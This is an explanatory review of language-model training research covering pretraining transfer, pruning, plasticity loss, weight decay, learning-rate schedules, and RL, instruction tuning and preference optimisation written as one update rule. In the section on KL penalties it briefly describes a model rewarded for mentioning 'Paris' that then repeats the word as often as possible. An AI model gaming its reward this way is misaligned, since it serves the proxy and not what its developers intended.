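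The models had to pick the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning. A program generated the proofs, using invented words ("Alice is a zorbi"). A problem's difficulty was its lookahead, the number of rounds of search needed to tell the right step from the wrong ones. Training began at a lookahead of 1, and the maximum rose by 1 each time the model got 98 per cent right. With 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, Pythia 1.4B reached a lookahead of 63 from its pretrained weights and 23 from random ones. Qwen3-0.6B reached 244 from pretrained weights and 35 from random ones. The pretrained Pythia had passed 23 with about 53 times less computation than the randomly initialised one, and the pretrained Qwen3 had passed 35 with about 117 times less.

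Because the words are invented, remembered facts can't explain the gap. Pretraining must have left something more general, perhaps circuits for following a chain of statements. Huang and colleagues also fitted curves suggesting that the fresh Qwen model would level off at a lookahead of about 120 and the pretrained one at about 324. If so, more training on the task would never close the gap. But these limits are extrapolated from a single run per condition, and the fresh model had reached only 61 when training stopped.

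### Counting the first model's training

All these savings leave out the tokens used to train the first model. In the Chinese experiment, the largest model started from an English parent trained on 110 billion tokens. Including those, continued pretraining took 180 billion tokens to match a model trained from random weights on 110 billion. By the formula P/n + C < S, continued pretraining uses fewer tokens once three later models share the parent, at about 107 billion each, including a third of the parent's tokens.

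In the proof experiment, Huang and colleagues also started from checkpoints saved early in Pythia's pretraining, which allows a finer calculation. The next table gives the computation needed to reach a lookahead of 24, in units of 10¹⁸ operations. The pretraining column is an estimate that assumes six operations per weight per token.

| Starting point | Pretraining | Training on the task | Total |
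|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0 | 1,640 | 1,640 |
| After 2.1 billion tokens | 18 | 259 | 277 |
| After 21 billion tokens | 178 | 203 | 381 |
| After 210 billion tokens | 1,780 | 28 | 1,808 |
| Finished model, 300 billion tokens | 2,540 | 28 | 2,568 |

A developer who downloads the finished model saves 98 per cent of the computation. One who has to pretrain it first, and wants it only for this task, uses over 50 per cent more computation than they would starting from random weights. But a very short pretraining run, on 2.1 billion tokens, takes only 18 units of computation and lowers the total by about 1,360. The early checkpoints might have done even better with a higher learning rate, since Huang and colleagues used the one they had tuned for the finished model.

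The balance also depends on how difficult the task is. Reaching a lookahead of 32 took 4,410 units from random weights and 74 from the finished model, so at that level the reduction in training justifies even the full 300 billion tokens of pretraining.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, tested whether a small model should start from random weights or from a larger model that has been pruned, meaning that some of its weights have been removed. They trained a network with the design of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 billion tokens, removed about half its weights by several methods, and trained what was left on another 50 billion. For each method, they also trained the same smaller network from random weights twice, once on the same 50 billion tokens and once on all 250 billion, to account for the larger model's training. They picked a learning rate for each run separately.

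| Pruning method | What it removes | Fresh, 50bn tokens | Pruned, 200bn + 50bn | Fresh, 250bn tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron depth | Whole layers | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Minitron width | Channels within layers | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| FLAP | Channels and attention heads | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Sheared LLaMA | Layers, channels and heads | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Wanda, unstructured | Single weights | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
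| SparseGPT, unstructured | Single weights | 61.9 | 67.5 | 66.3 |

The scores are average accuracies on eight benchmarks. When both models trained on 50 billion tokens, the pruned model scored higher in every comparison, by 3.7 to 8.8 points. When the fresh model also trained on the parent's tokens, the differences shrank to between 0.6 and 1.8 points, and each model scored higher in some comparisons. Xu and colleagues conclude that a longer fresh run catches up with pruning that removes whole components, but not with pruning that removes single weights. Their results don't fully fit this conclusion, since FLAP and Sheared LLaMA remove whole components and still scored slightly higher than the fresh model. With one run for each setting, differences this small may be noise.

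The comparison also matched tokens rather than computation. The parent had 8 billion weights and the pruned models about 4.5 billion, so for the methods that remove whole components, the pruning route used about 60 per cent more computation than the fresh run of 250 billion tokens. At equal computation, the fresh models would have trained on more tokens and probably scored higher. The advantage of pruning also shrank as Xu and colleagues removed more of the parent, and it nearly disappeared when they removed 81 per cent.

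### The case of PubMedBERT

The best-known evidence for training from scratch is PubMedBERT, a model the size of BERT base that Gu and colleagues released in 2021. They trained it from random weights on abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. It did better on biomedical tasks than models that started from the general-purpose BERT and continued training on similar text. Peña and Herbold cite it as showing that training from scratch can work better when a field has abundant text of its own.

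PubMedBERT differed from the continued models in its vocabulary as well as its starting weights. The continued models kept BERT's tokenizer, which cuts "naloxone", a common drug name, into four meaningless pieces, so they had to use some of their capacity to put such words back together. Gu and colleagues built their vocabulary from PubMed, which kept these words whole. To separate the effect of the weights from that of the vocabulary, a researcher would have to train four models, one for each combination of old or new weights with old or new vocabulary. Old weights can be combined with a new vocabulary because a developer can replace the tokenizer and keep most of the trained weights.

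Peña and Herbold's experiment suggests that a specialised vocabulary alone is not enough to make a model trained from random weights outperform a continued one. All their fresh models used tokenizers built from software-engineering text, and nearly all still performed worse than the continued models, though the low learning rate makes this weak evidence.

Training from random weights was also easier to justify in 2021. BERT had been trained on only about 3.3 billion tokens of general text, and PubMed's abstracts come to about as much. Gu and colleagues could therefore replace nearly all of what the continued models gained from BERT by training on biomedical text instead. A current open model is trained on thousands of times as much text as BERT, usually including a good deal of biomedical literature. The Pile, for instance, contains both PubMed abstracts and full papers.

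Later developers of medical models have mostly continued training general ones, and Almeida and colleagues list medicine among the fields where this has become popular. Meditron (2023) started from Llama 2 and BioMistral (2024) from Mistral 7B. These choices don't settle the dispute, because most research groups couldn't have afforded to train a model with seven billion or more weights from scratch.

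## When does earlier training get in the way?

Earlier training can leave a model worse than one trained from random weights on the same new data, even ignoring the compute used for the earlier training. This happens mainly when there is a lot of new data, because a model that starts from random weights then gets enough training to catch up. It is less clear how much new data this takes for a language model, and whether developers use close to that amount.

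### Evidence from image models

In 2018, most developers of systems that find objects in photographs started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a set of over a million labelled pictures. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, trained the same systems from random weights on COCO, a set of about 118,000 photographs with the objects marked. After 180,000 training steps, one network scored 36.8 for box accuracy when trained from random weights and 40.3 when pretrained. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.3 from random weights and 41.1 with pretraining. The network trained from random weights needed about as much computation to catch up as the pretrained one used for its ImageNet training and later training combined.

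Pretraining on ImageNet saved time but didn't improve the final result. It also did little harm, except on a stricter measure that counts only closely fitting boxes, where networks trained from random weights scored 0.8 to 1.0 points higher. The reason, He and colleagues suggest, is that ImageNet labels identify what is in a picture but not where it is.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found clearer harm from earlier training. They trained one image classifier on half of a dataset and then on all of it (a warm start), and another on the whole dataset from random weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the warm-started classifier got 74.4 per cent of new pictures right, and the one trained from random weights got 78.0 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they got 35.0 and 41.4 per cent.

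The warm-started networks fitted their training pictures as well as the fresh ones did, but did worse on pictures they hadn't seen. Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap, but then training took about as long as it did from random weights. The weights of those networks ended up almost uncorrelated with their starting values, so the second round of training had apparently erased most of the effect of the first.

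These networks trained many times on a small set of images. Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, so a warm start has less overfitting to make worse. This penalty may therefore matter little for them.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network to tell apart two ImageNet classes, such as cats and houses, then another two, and so on for thousands of pairs. The network got up to 88 per cent right on early pairs, but by the 2,000th pair it did no better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

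In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, adding five classes at a time and keeping the old ones in the training data. Up to 40 classes, the network was more accurate than one retrained from random weights. With all 100 classes, it was 5 per cent less accurate, and many of its units had almost stopped responding to any input. The researchers prevented this by continually giving new random weights to a few of the least used units.

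They didn't test language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much. A language model doesn't usually go through 2,000 changes of task, and the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained with replay did about as well as retrained ones after a single change of text. But reaching 40 classes took only eight rounds, and a laboratory that updates its model every three months would complete eight rounds in two years. Nobody seems to have compared a language model with a retrained one after that many rounds.

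### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, is the best-known system to do better without first learning from human games. The original AlphaGo first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, so its first moves were random, and it learned only from its own games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

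DeepMind had also changed the network and the search method, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of human games. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, because it used much the same network design and learning method but started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. (Master also used some hand-designed inputs, so even this comparison isn't clean.)

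Unlike language, Go has a perfect simulator, as Hernandez and colleagues point out. A program can play as many games as its computers allow, and the rules determine who won. Even random play produces a winner, so the program can learn from its first game onward. By contrast, a language model with random weights and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about one chance in 10⁵¹ of writing any particular ten-token answer, so reinforcement learning from that starting point would almost never find anything to reward.

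A model can learn to play Go well from the rules alone by playing against itself. Most of what people want from a language model, such as facts, languages and conventions, can't be learned through self-play because it comes from other people.

### Ossification in language models

Hernandez and colleagues found that their smallest pretrained networks (around a million weights) performed poorly when Python was plentiful. They called this ossification, meaning that the weights had hardened and no longer adapted well. Some small pretrained networks never caught up with networks trained from random weights, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as they should have needed to come within 1 per cent of their best performance. The effective data transferred went from positive to negative as the amount of Python grew.

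They had done little tuning, though, and thought that better settings might fix the problem or large models might not have it. *Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning* (2023) reports the same pattern in models of molecules, where pretraining helped with small datasets and hurt with large ones.

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, studied the problem much more thoroughly, with over 450 training runs on models of 15 million to 1 billion weights. They first trained each model on D₁ tokens of web text, then on D₂ new tokens. They kept some models the same size and trained them next on code or mathematics. They enlarged others, usually to twice their size, by widening them or by stacking a copy of all the layers on top, and continued training them on web text.

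They varied D₁ and D₂ separately and fitted one formula to the final loss:

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ · log D₁) + E

- L is the loss on held-out text of the kind used in the second round of training.
- E is the loss that would remain however many tokens the model trained on.
- A sets the overall scale.
- D₁^(−α₁) is the head start. It shrinks as D₁ grows, so a model with more earlier training starts the new text at a lower loss.
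- D₂^(−α₂) is the ordinary gain from new tokens.
- α₃ · log D₁, with a natural logarithm, is the obstacle. It brings the exponent of D₂ closer to zero as D₁ grows, so new tokens lower the loss more slowly.

Earlier training gets in the way much more when a model is grown by stacking. Liew and Kato also fitted the formula across model sizes, adding a term for size, and found α₂ = 0.119 and α₃ = 0.003 for stacking. After 74 billion earlier tokens, whose natural logarithm is 25, the exponent of D₂ is −0.119 + 0.075, or −0.044. For fresh models trained on the same web text, it is −0.092. Doubling the new tokens removes about 3 per cent of the token-dependent part of the loss in a stacked model and about 6 per cent in a fresh one. For code, the same calculation gives about 7 per cent for a continued model and 7.5 per cent for a fresh one.

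The fit errors also support this. When Liew and Kato left out the α₃ term, prediction error rose by about a third for code but nearly tripled for stacking.

### Where more earlier training would start to hurt

The formula implies that a longer-trained starting model eventually becomes the worse choice. D₂^(α₃ · log D₁) equals D₁^(α₃ · log D₂), since both are e^(α₃ · log D₁ · log D₂). The formula can therefore take this form:

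L = A · D₂^(−α₂) · D₁^(−α₁ + α₃ · log D₂) + E

D₁ now appears only once, and its exponent is zero when log D₂ = α₁/α₃, which means

D₂ = exp(α₁/α₃)

At a certain number of new tokens, the amount of earlier training (D₁) makes no difference to the loss, so the loss curves for all values of D₁ meet there. More earlier training lowers the loss when there are fewer new tokens than this and raises it when there are more.

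Putting the fitted coefficients into this equation gives the following meeting points:

| Second round of training | Models in the fit | α₁ | α₃ | New tokens at the meeting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking, web text | Several sizes | 0.087 | 0.003 | 3.9 trillion |
| Same size, code | Several sizes | 0.048 | 0.001 | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Same size, code | 100 million weights | 0.106 | 0.004 | 320 billion |
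| Same size, code with 25% replay | 100 million weights | 0.424 | 0.018 | 17 billion |
| Widening, web text | 100 million weights | 0.549 | 0.024 | 8.6 billion |

These numbers are too unstable to plan with. The two fits for code without replay differ by a factor of about two billion. Rounding alone can change the result greatly, because α₃ is small and appears inside an exponential. An α₃ published as 0.003 could be anything from 0.0025 to 0.0035, which puts the meeting point for stacking between 62 billion and 1,300 trillion tokens.

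Liew and Kato tested directly whether a model with less earlier training eventually overtakes one with more, but couldn't confirm it. They stacked a model of 15 million weights to twice its size and trained it on up to 27.7 billion new tokens. After 18.5 billion, the version with 0.3 billion earlier tokens was ahead of the one with 9.2 billion by 0.008, about twice the estimated noise. After 27.7 billion, it was behind by 0.002, well within the noise.

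They also grew a model from 0.5 billion to 1 billion weights and trained it on up to 258 billion new tokens. The version trained on 74 billion tokens before growing stayed ahead of the one trained on 9 billion throughout, but its lead in loss fell from 0.0083 at 148 billion new tokens to 0.0043 at 258 billion. If the lead kept shrinking by the same amount with each doubling of the new data, it would disappear at around 500 billion new tokens. But each loss has an error of 0.0012 to 0.0016, so this is a guess.

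They report a different crossover for the same pair of sizes. With few new tokens, every grown model did better than a 1-billion-weight model trained from random weights. With more, the grown models levelled off and the model trained from random weights overtook them, even though the comparison counts only new tokens and leaves out the grown models' earlier training.

This matters most to a developer who wants a bigger model than the one they have. Liew and Kato estimate that for a starting model of 100 billion weights, the advantage of stacking disappears at about 13 trillion tokens. A stacked model trained on 13 trillion tokens before growing and 13 trillion after would only match a fresh model of the same final size trained on 13 trillion. But the largest model they trained had 1 billion weights, so that figure is a very long extrapolation.

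Liew and Kato looked for the cause in several measurements. The clearest trend was in the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient. When models of 1 billion weights moved on to code, those with more earlier training had larger gradient norms. Liew and Kato take this to mean that the weights are in a steep and sensitive region, where further training is difficult. For grown models, their text and figure caption give opposite directions for the trend. The size of the weights showed no clear trend. These results are correlational, so they don't establish that steepness slows learning.

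It does suggest that "ossification" may be the wrong picture. Bone is stiff, and these models seem to be fragile.

### Overtrained models that fine-tune worse

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found more direct evidence of fragility. They took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an older model from Ai2 with about a billion weights, and gave each the same instruction tuning, choosing the best learning rate for each one. Before instruction tuning, the checkpoints kept improving up to the last one, at 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, the checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens beat the last one by up to 3 per cent on a test of following instructions and by about 2 per cent on science questions. Overall, the last checkpoint did about as well after tuning as the one from 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of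 pretraining brought no overall gain in the tuned model.

The learning rate fell during pretraining, so later checkpoints differed from earlier ones in learning rate as well as training length. To separate the two effects, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run, and then added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Up to a point, the benefit of more pretraining outweighed this damage. Beyond that point, the noisy models got worse with more pretraining.

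They worked out why this happens in a very simple case, a linear network with two layers. Such a network learns the features of its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. If σₙ is the strength of feature n, d the width of the network and γ² the variance of the noise on each weight, then learning feature n changes the loss after noise by at least

(2dγ² − σₙ) · σₙ

Learning the feature improves the network by σₙ², but noise can then degrade it by an additional 2dγ²σₙ. An early, strong feature is therefore worth learning, but a late feature with σₙ below 2dγ² makes the noisy network worse, even though it improves the network without noise.

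Fine-tuning moves the weights, and it affected the small models in much the same way as random noise. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned them on six tasks and tuned the learning rate for each. With enough pretraining, performance on the new task eventually got worse for two of the six tasks, and performance on the original web text got worse for four. A lower learning rate does less damage, but it can leave the model worse at the new task.

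OLMo-1B began to show the problem only after an extreme amount of pretraining, about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per weight. Springer and colleagues didn't see it in a model with 7 billion weights at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per weight, so larger models may also develop the problem with more pretraining. For comparison, Olmo 3 7B was trained on about 850 tokens per weight, and Meta's Llama 3 8B on about 1,900.

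At more ordinary amounts of pretraining, training for longer still seems to help. The finished Pythia model that Gupta and colleagues used had been trained on over 700 tokens per weight and was a better starting point than its earlier checkpoints.

### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay is a small pull on every weight towards zero. At each step, after the usual update, the training program also subtracts a fraction of the weight:

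θ ← θ − η · λ · θ

Here η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. With the usual λ of 0.1 and a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴, each weight shrinks by 0.004 per cent per step. Earlier results had suggested that weight decay might help with plasticity. Ash and Adams closed most of the gap in their image models by shrinking the trained weights and adding a little noise before each new round. A penalty on large weights also helped in several of Dohare and colleagues' experiments.

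In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested weight decay in language models of 0.5 to 4 billion weights. They pretrained otherwise identical models with different values of the weight decay coefficient λ, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. With 20 pretraining tokens per weight, a λ of 1.0 gave the best average after fine-tuning on the six reasoning tasks. With 140 tokens per weight, the best value they tried was 0.3.

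The base model with the lowest pretraining loss was often not the one that performed best after fine-tuning. At 140 tokens per weight, the pretraining loss was 2.609 with λ = 0.1, 2.621 with λ = 0.3, and 2.706 with λ = 1.0. After fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, both models with higher λ did better than the model with λ = 0.1.

In Han and colleagues' results, the base model's general ability dropped at the highest decay setting, although they conclude that stronger decay doesn't seem to hurt it. At 140 tokens per weight, average accuracy on five general benchmarks before fine-tuning was 61 per cent with a λ of 0.1, 60 with 0.3 and 56 with 1.0. A λ of 0.3 therefore looks like the sensible choice.

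The models in each comparison differed only in λ, so it is fairly safe to credit the improvement to weight decay. The improvement may not carry over to current models, since 140 tokens per weight is far less than most of them get. Han and colleagues say that in heavily overtrained models, a lower pretraining loss may be worth more than plasticity. In a summary for Harvard's Kempner Institute, *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026), they leave open what happens in much larger models and in models trained heavily with reinforcement learning.

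### Pretraining without lowering the learning rate

Another remedy is to skip learning rate decay at the end of pretraining. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion weights with a constant learning rate after warm-up, and others with several kinds of decay. They then gave all the models the same instruction tuning, but searched separately for the best learning rate for each. The table gives the difference between the constant rate and the best schedule with decay. A positive number means a higher loss in the third column and a better score in the fourth.

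| Model | Training before instruction tuning | Loss before instruction tuning | Average score after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Pretraining | +0.071 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion | Pretraining | +0.127 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion | Pretraining and midtraining | +0.062 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion | Pretraining and midtraining | +0.102 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion | Pretraining on 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion | The same, then midtraining on 500 billion | +0.055 | +1.4 |

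In all six comparisons, the constant learning rate gave a worse base model but a better tuned one. The gains after tuning are small, and 0.3 points could easily be noise, but their consistency makes chance a less likely explanation for all of them. The last two rows are particularly useful because that model was trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight, close to the ratio at which further pretraining began to make OLMo-1B worse after tuning.

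Yano and colleagues explain the result by sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises when the weights move, which they measure as the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. The models whose learning rate had decayed were two to three times as sharp as those with a constant rate, and among the 1-billion-weight models, sharper ones tended to score lower after instruction tuning. That fits the fragility Springer and colleagues found. Part of the decline in OLMo-1B may also have come from its falling learning rate, although the small models with a full decay show that this can't be the whole explanation.

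This remedy takes almost no extra work for a developer who already uses an infinite learning rate schedule, since they can fine-tune the copy from before the decay as well. Someone who downloads a finished model can't use either remedy, because both have to happen during pretraining. Yano and colleagues therefore recommend that developers release models whose learning rate hasn't decayed.

Neither stronger weight decay nor starting from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate fell has been shown to help in the long second rounds of training that Liew and Kato studied. They used a weight decay of 0.1 throughout, so stronger decay remains untested there. When they started from the earlier checkpoints, the slowdown remained for both code and stacking.

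## Are pretraining, instruction tuning and preference optimisation separate stages or one process?

Stronger weight decay and a constant learning rate can each make a base model worse but improve the model after tuning. Developers who use them are already judging pretraining by its effect on later phases. Some researchers argue that the phases are one process. If so, someone who downloads a checkpoint and trains it further is resuming that process, and the choice of text, its proportions and its timing are what matter. The mathematics behind this argument is sound, but it proves less than it seems to, and experiments show that the order of training matters a great deal.

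### One update with different coefficients

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a mathematics model, puts the usual methods into a common form. Apart from averaging over examples, each step moves the model's weights in the direction

Σ c_t · ∇ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here x is the prompt (empty in pretraining), y_t is the token at position t of the text that follows it, and c_t is a coefficient. A positive coefficient makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative one makes it less likely. The methods differ in where the text comes from and what sets the coefficient:

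| Method | Who writes the text | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | Mostly people, sometimes other models | 1 on every token |
| Instruction tuning | People or other models | 1 on the answer, 0 on the request |
| Direct preference optimisation | Usually other models or an earlier copy of this one | Positive on the better answer, negative on the worse |
| Policy-gradient reinforcement learning | The model itself | The reward, usually minus an average |

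Pretraining and instruction tuning update the model along the gradient of the next-token loss, with its sign reversed. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, Σ p(y) · r(y), summed over all possible answers y. Since ∇p = p · ∇log p, the gradient is Σ p(y) · r(y) · ∇log p(y), which is the average of r · ∇log p over answers the model generates. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each token's gradient has the coefficient r.

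Developers normally subtract the average reward for the prompt, which makes the estimate less noisy. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones get a coefficient of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.

Direct preference optimisation, the most common kind of preference optimisation, compares a better answer y⁺ with a worse one y⁻. It uses the probabilities p₀ from the starting model as a reference:

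m = b · [log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))]

The loss is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The coefficient is therefore b · σ(−m) on the better answer and −b · σ(−m) on the worse one, where b is a constant. At the first step, m is 0 and the coefficients are ±0.5b. When m reaches 3, they are about ±0.05b, so a pair that the model already separates well has little further effect.

This common form is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chain rule gives a gradient of this form to any loss that depends on the weights only through token log-probabilities, including a loss that trains the model to write nonsense.

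### Reinforcement learning as next-token training

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, make a stronger claim. They show that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards can be next-token training on a particular dataset. Let P be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly, which is the sum of p(y) over all correct answers. Then

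∇ log P = (1/P) · Σ_correct p(y) · ∇ log p(y)

The right-hand side is the average of ∇log p(y) over the model's own correct answers. So each step that raises log P is instruction tuning on the correct answers the model currently writes. In practice, the model writes several answers, and each correct one gets a coefficient of 1 divided by the fraction that are correct. If two of eight are correct, the coefficient is 4. Wrong answers get 0 rather than a negative coefficient. The ordinary policy gradient favours the same correct answers but gives more weight to prompts the model already tends to answer correctly.

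Song and colleagues built a trainer that stores every example, from web text to the model's own answers, as a list of tokens with a coefficient for each. In their framework, the usual sequence of phases is the special case in which all the data comes from one source at a time. Unlike the other sources, however, the model's own answers change as the model is trained.

### Rewards as evidence

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty makes it a way of updating on evidence. The quantity to maximise is

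J(p) = Σ p(y) · r(y) − b · Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/p₀(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The constant b sets the strength of the penalty. Collecting the terms gives

J(p) = −b · Σ p(y) · log[ p(y) / (p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/b)) ]

Now let Z be the sum of p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/b) over all answers, and define p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/b)/Z, which adds up to one. Then

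J(p) = b · log Z − b · Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/p*(y))

Z doesn't depend on p, and the last sum is another KL divergence, so J is highest when p = p*. The best possible model is therefore

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/b)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the updated probability is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of the evidence. Here the starting model is the prior and exp(r/b) is the likelihood. Suppose b is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reader finds the text inoffensive. Then p* is the distribution of the starting model's texts, given that the reader finds them inoffensive. A developer could get the same distribution without further training by sampling from the starting model and discarding texts the reader finds offensive.

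Direct preference optimisation is designed to reach the same optimum. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = b · log(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + b · log Z. Subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt cancels the Z term and leaves m. The method can therefore train directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

Without the KL penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. The forum version of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* gives the example of a model that earned a reward for any text containing the word "Paris". The model ended up mentioning Paris as often as possible, although once would have been enough.

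Some replies there dispute the Bayesian reading. One commenter calls staying close to web text "more of a hack" and would rather put everything that matters, including variety, into the reward. Another thinks the penalty is important because the feedback may never be good enough to trust fully. They disagree partly about whether a language model should choose the best action or represent a range of plausible texts.

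The formula also describes an optimum that training may be unable to reach. Suppose one answer earns a reward of r and all others earn 0. At the optimum, the odds of that answer are exp(r/b) times what they were. To raise its probability from 0.01 to 0.9, the odds must grow 891-fold, so r/b must be about 6.8. To raise it from one in a million to 0.9, the odds must grow about 9 million-fold, so r/b must be about 16.

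On paper, the second answer needs a reward only 2.4 times as large. But the model has to write an answer before a reward can reinforce it. In 1,000 samples, the first answer would almost certainly appear, while the second would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing at all. Even if Ai2 had spent all 717,000 answers from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning on this one prompt, the chance of seeing it would have been only about half. In instruction tuning someone else supplies the answer, and the first update already makes it more likely. (Training on easier prompts could also make it more likely before it ever appears, though researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can add skills.)

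### Phases that already overlap

Developers already mix the phases to some extent. Song and colleagues point out that OpenAI included a pretraining loss in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning (2022) to limit forgetting. Developers also add instruction data to midtraining. According to Tu and colleagues, if about 1 per cent of the training examples are instructions, the model later needs much less instruction tuning and reinforcement learning is more effective.

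Liu and colleagues saw almost no benefit from instruction data in their small models. Including 5 per cent instruction data in midtraining changed the loss of their 1-billion-weight model after fine-tuning by no more than 0.002 on each of four tasks. They measured the loss after fine-tuning rather than how much fine-tuning was needed, so the two findings may be compatible.

Reinforcement learning can also inform midtraining, the stage before it. *ReMiT* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used a model that had been through reinforcement learning to set each token's coefficient when midtraining a new model. Tokens that the first model predicted much better than the new one, often words like "Therefore" and "So", got coefficients above 1. This raised the average over ten benchmarks by 3 per cent, and a gain of over 2 per cent remained after post-training.

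They also found that the finished model's token probabilities were much closer to the midtrained model's than to the pretrained model's, and concluded that midtraining is a turning point. But reinforcement learning starts from the midtrained model, so we should expect some closeness.

Two projects in 2025 used reinforcement learning on ordinary text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason before predicting what came next, and rewarded correct predictions. On the hardest positions in mathematical text, the trained model was right 23.8 per cent of the time, against 20.4 per cent for the original model predicting without reasoning. Despite the paper's title, this was further training of an existing model, which had 14 billion weights and had already learned to reason from the outputs of a stronger one.

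Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, started from an ordinary base model, Qwen3-1.7B. At one random position in each document, the model writes a short thought and then predicts the next token. The reward is

r = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p̄(next token | text)

where p̄ is a slowly updated average of the model, predicting without a thought. A thought earns a positive reward if it makes the real next token more likely than p̄ does. No answer key is necessary. After training on a billion tokens of text, the researchers gave every version the same instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. These are average scores on mathematics and science benchmarks:

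| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Next-token training on the same text | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| RLP on the same text | 36.0 | 42.5 |

RLP's lead over next-token training halved after post-training, from 5.2 points to a still useful 2.6, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues say the gains compound. Because writing thoughts takes extra computation, they also compared RLP with next-token training on 35 times as much data, and RLP stayed ahead.

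Both projects show that reinforcement learning can begin before instruction tuning. They don't show that it could replace most of pretraining, because both started from models that could already write sensible thoughts.

### Who writes the text

The source of the text matters even when the coefficients are the same. *DeepSeekMath* describes two training runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights on mathematics problems. Both gave correct answers a coefficient of 1 and wrong answers 0. The first run used only answers from the starting model, while the second used answers from the current model as it trained. The two did about equally well early on, but the second was clearly ahead later, when the current model's answers had become more different from those of the starting model.

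Dong and colleagues found a much larger difference when they trained the same model on the same mathematical text in two ways. On a set of hard problems, their reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 51.2 to 56.3, while next-token training lowered it to 10.7. A further round of reinforcement learning raised the second model's score to only 13.0. The next-token training probably taught the model to write like the published solutions, without the long reasoning it had relied on.

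*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points to a related limit of the shared form. Instruction tuning can be written as a policy-gradient update with a coefficient of 1, but the context for each token still comes from the demonstration. During training, the model only continues correct text written by someone else, so it doesn't practise recovering from its own mistakes.

### The tie to the starting model

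With unlimited data and a large enough network, next-token training would reach the distribution of its data from any starting point. The optimum of penalised reinforcement learning, however, always depends on p₀, the pretrained model's distribution. If two answers earn the same reward, they keep the relative probabilities they had after pretraining.

In practice, this difference is smaller, because a short run at a low learning rate stays near its starting point whatever the loss. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. Dong and colleagues used no penalty.

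Adding a penalty also has different effects from keeping earlier data in the mix. Song and colleagues tried both while using reinforcement learning to train a model with 0.76 billion weights on mathematics. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting, but the strongest also substantially lowered mathematics scores. Mixing in up to 5 per cent midtraining data reduced the loss on that kind of text and left mathematics accuracy almost unchanged, but lowered accuracy on code.

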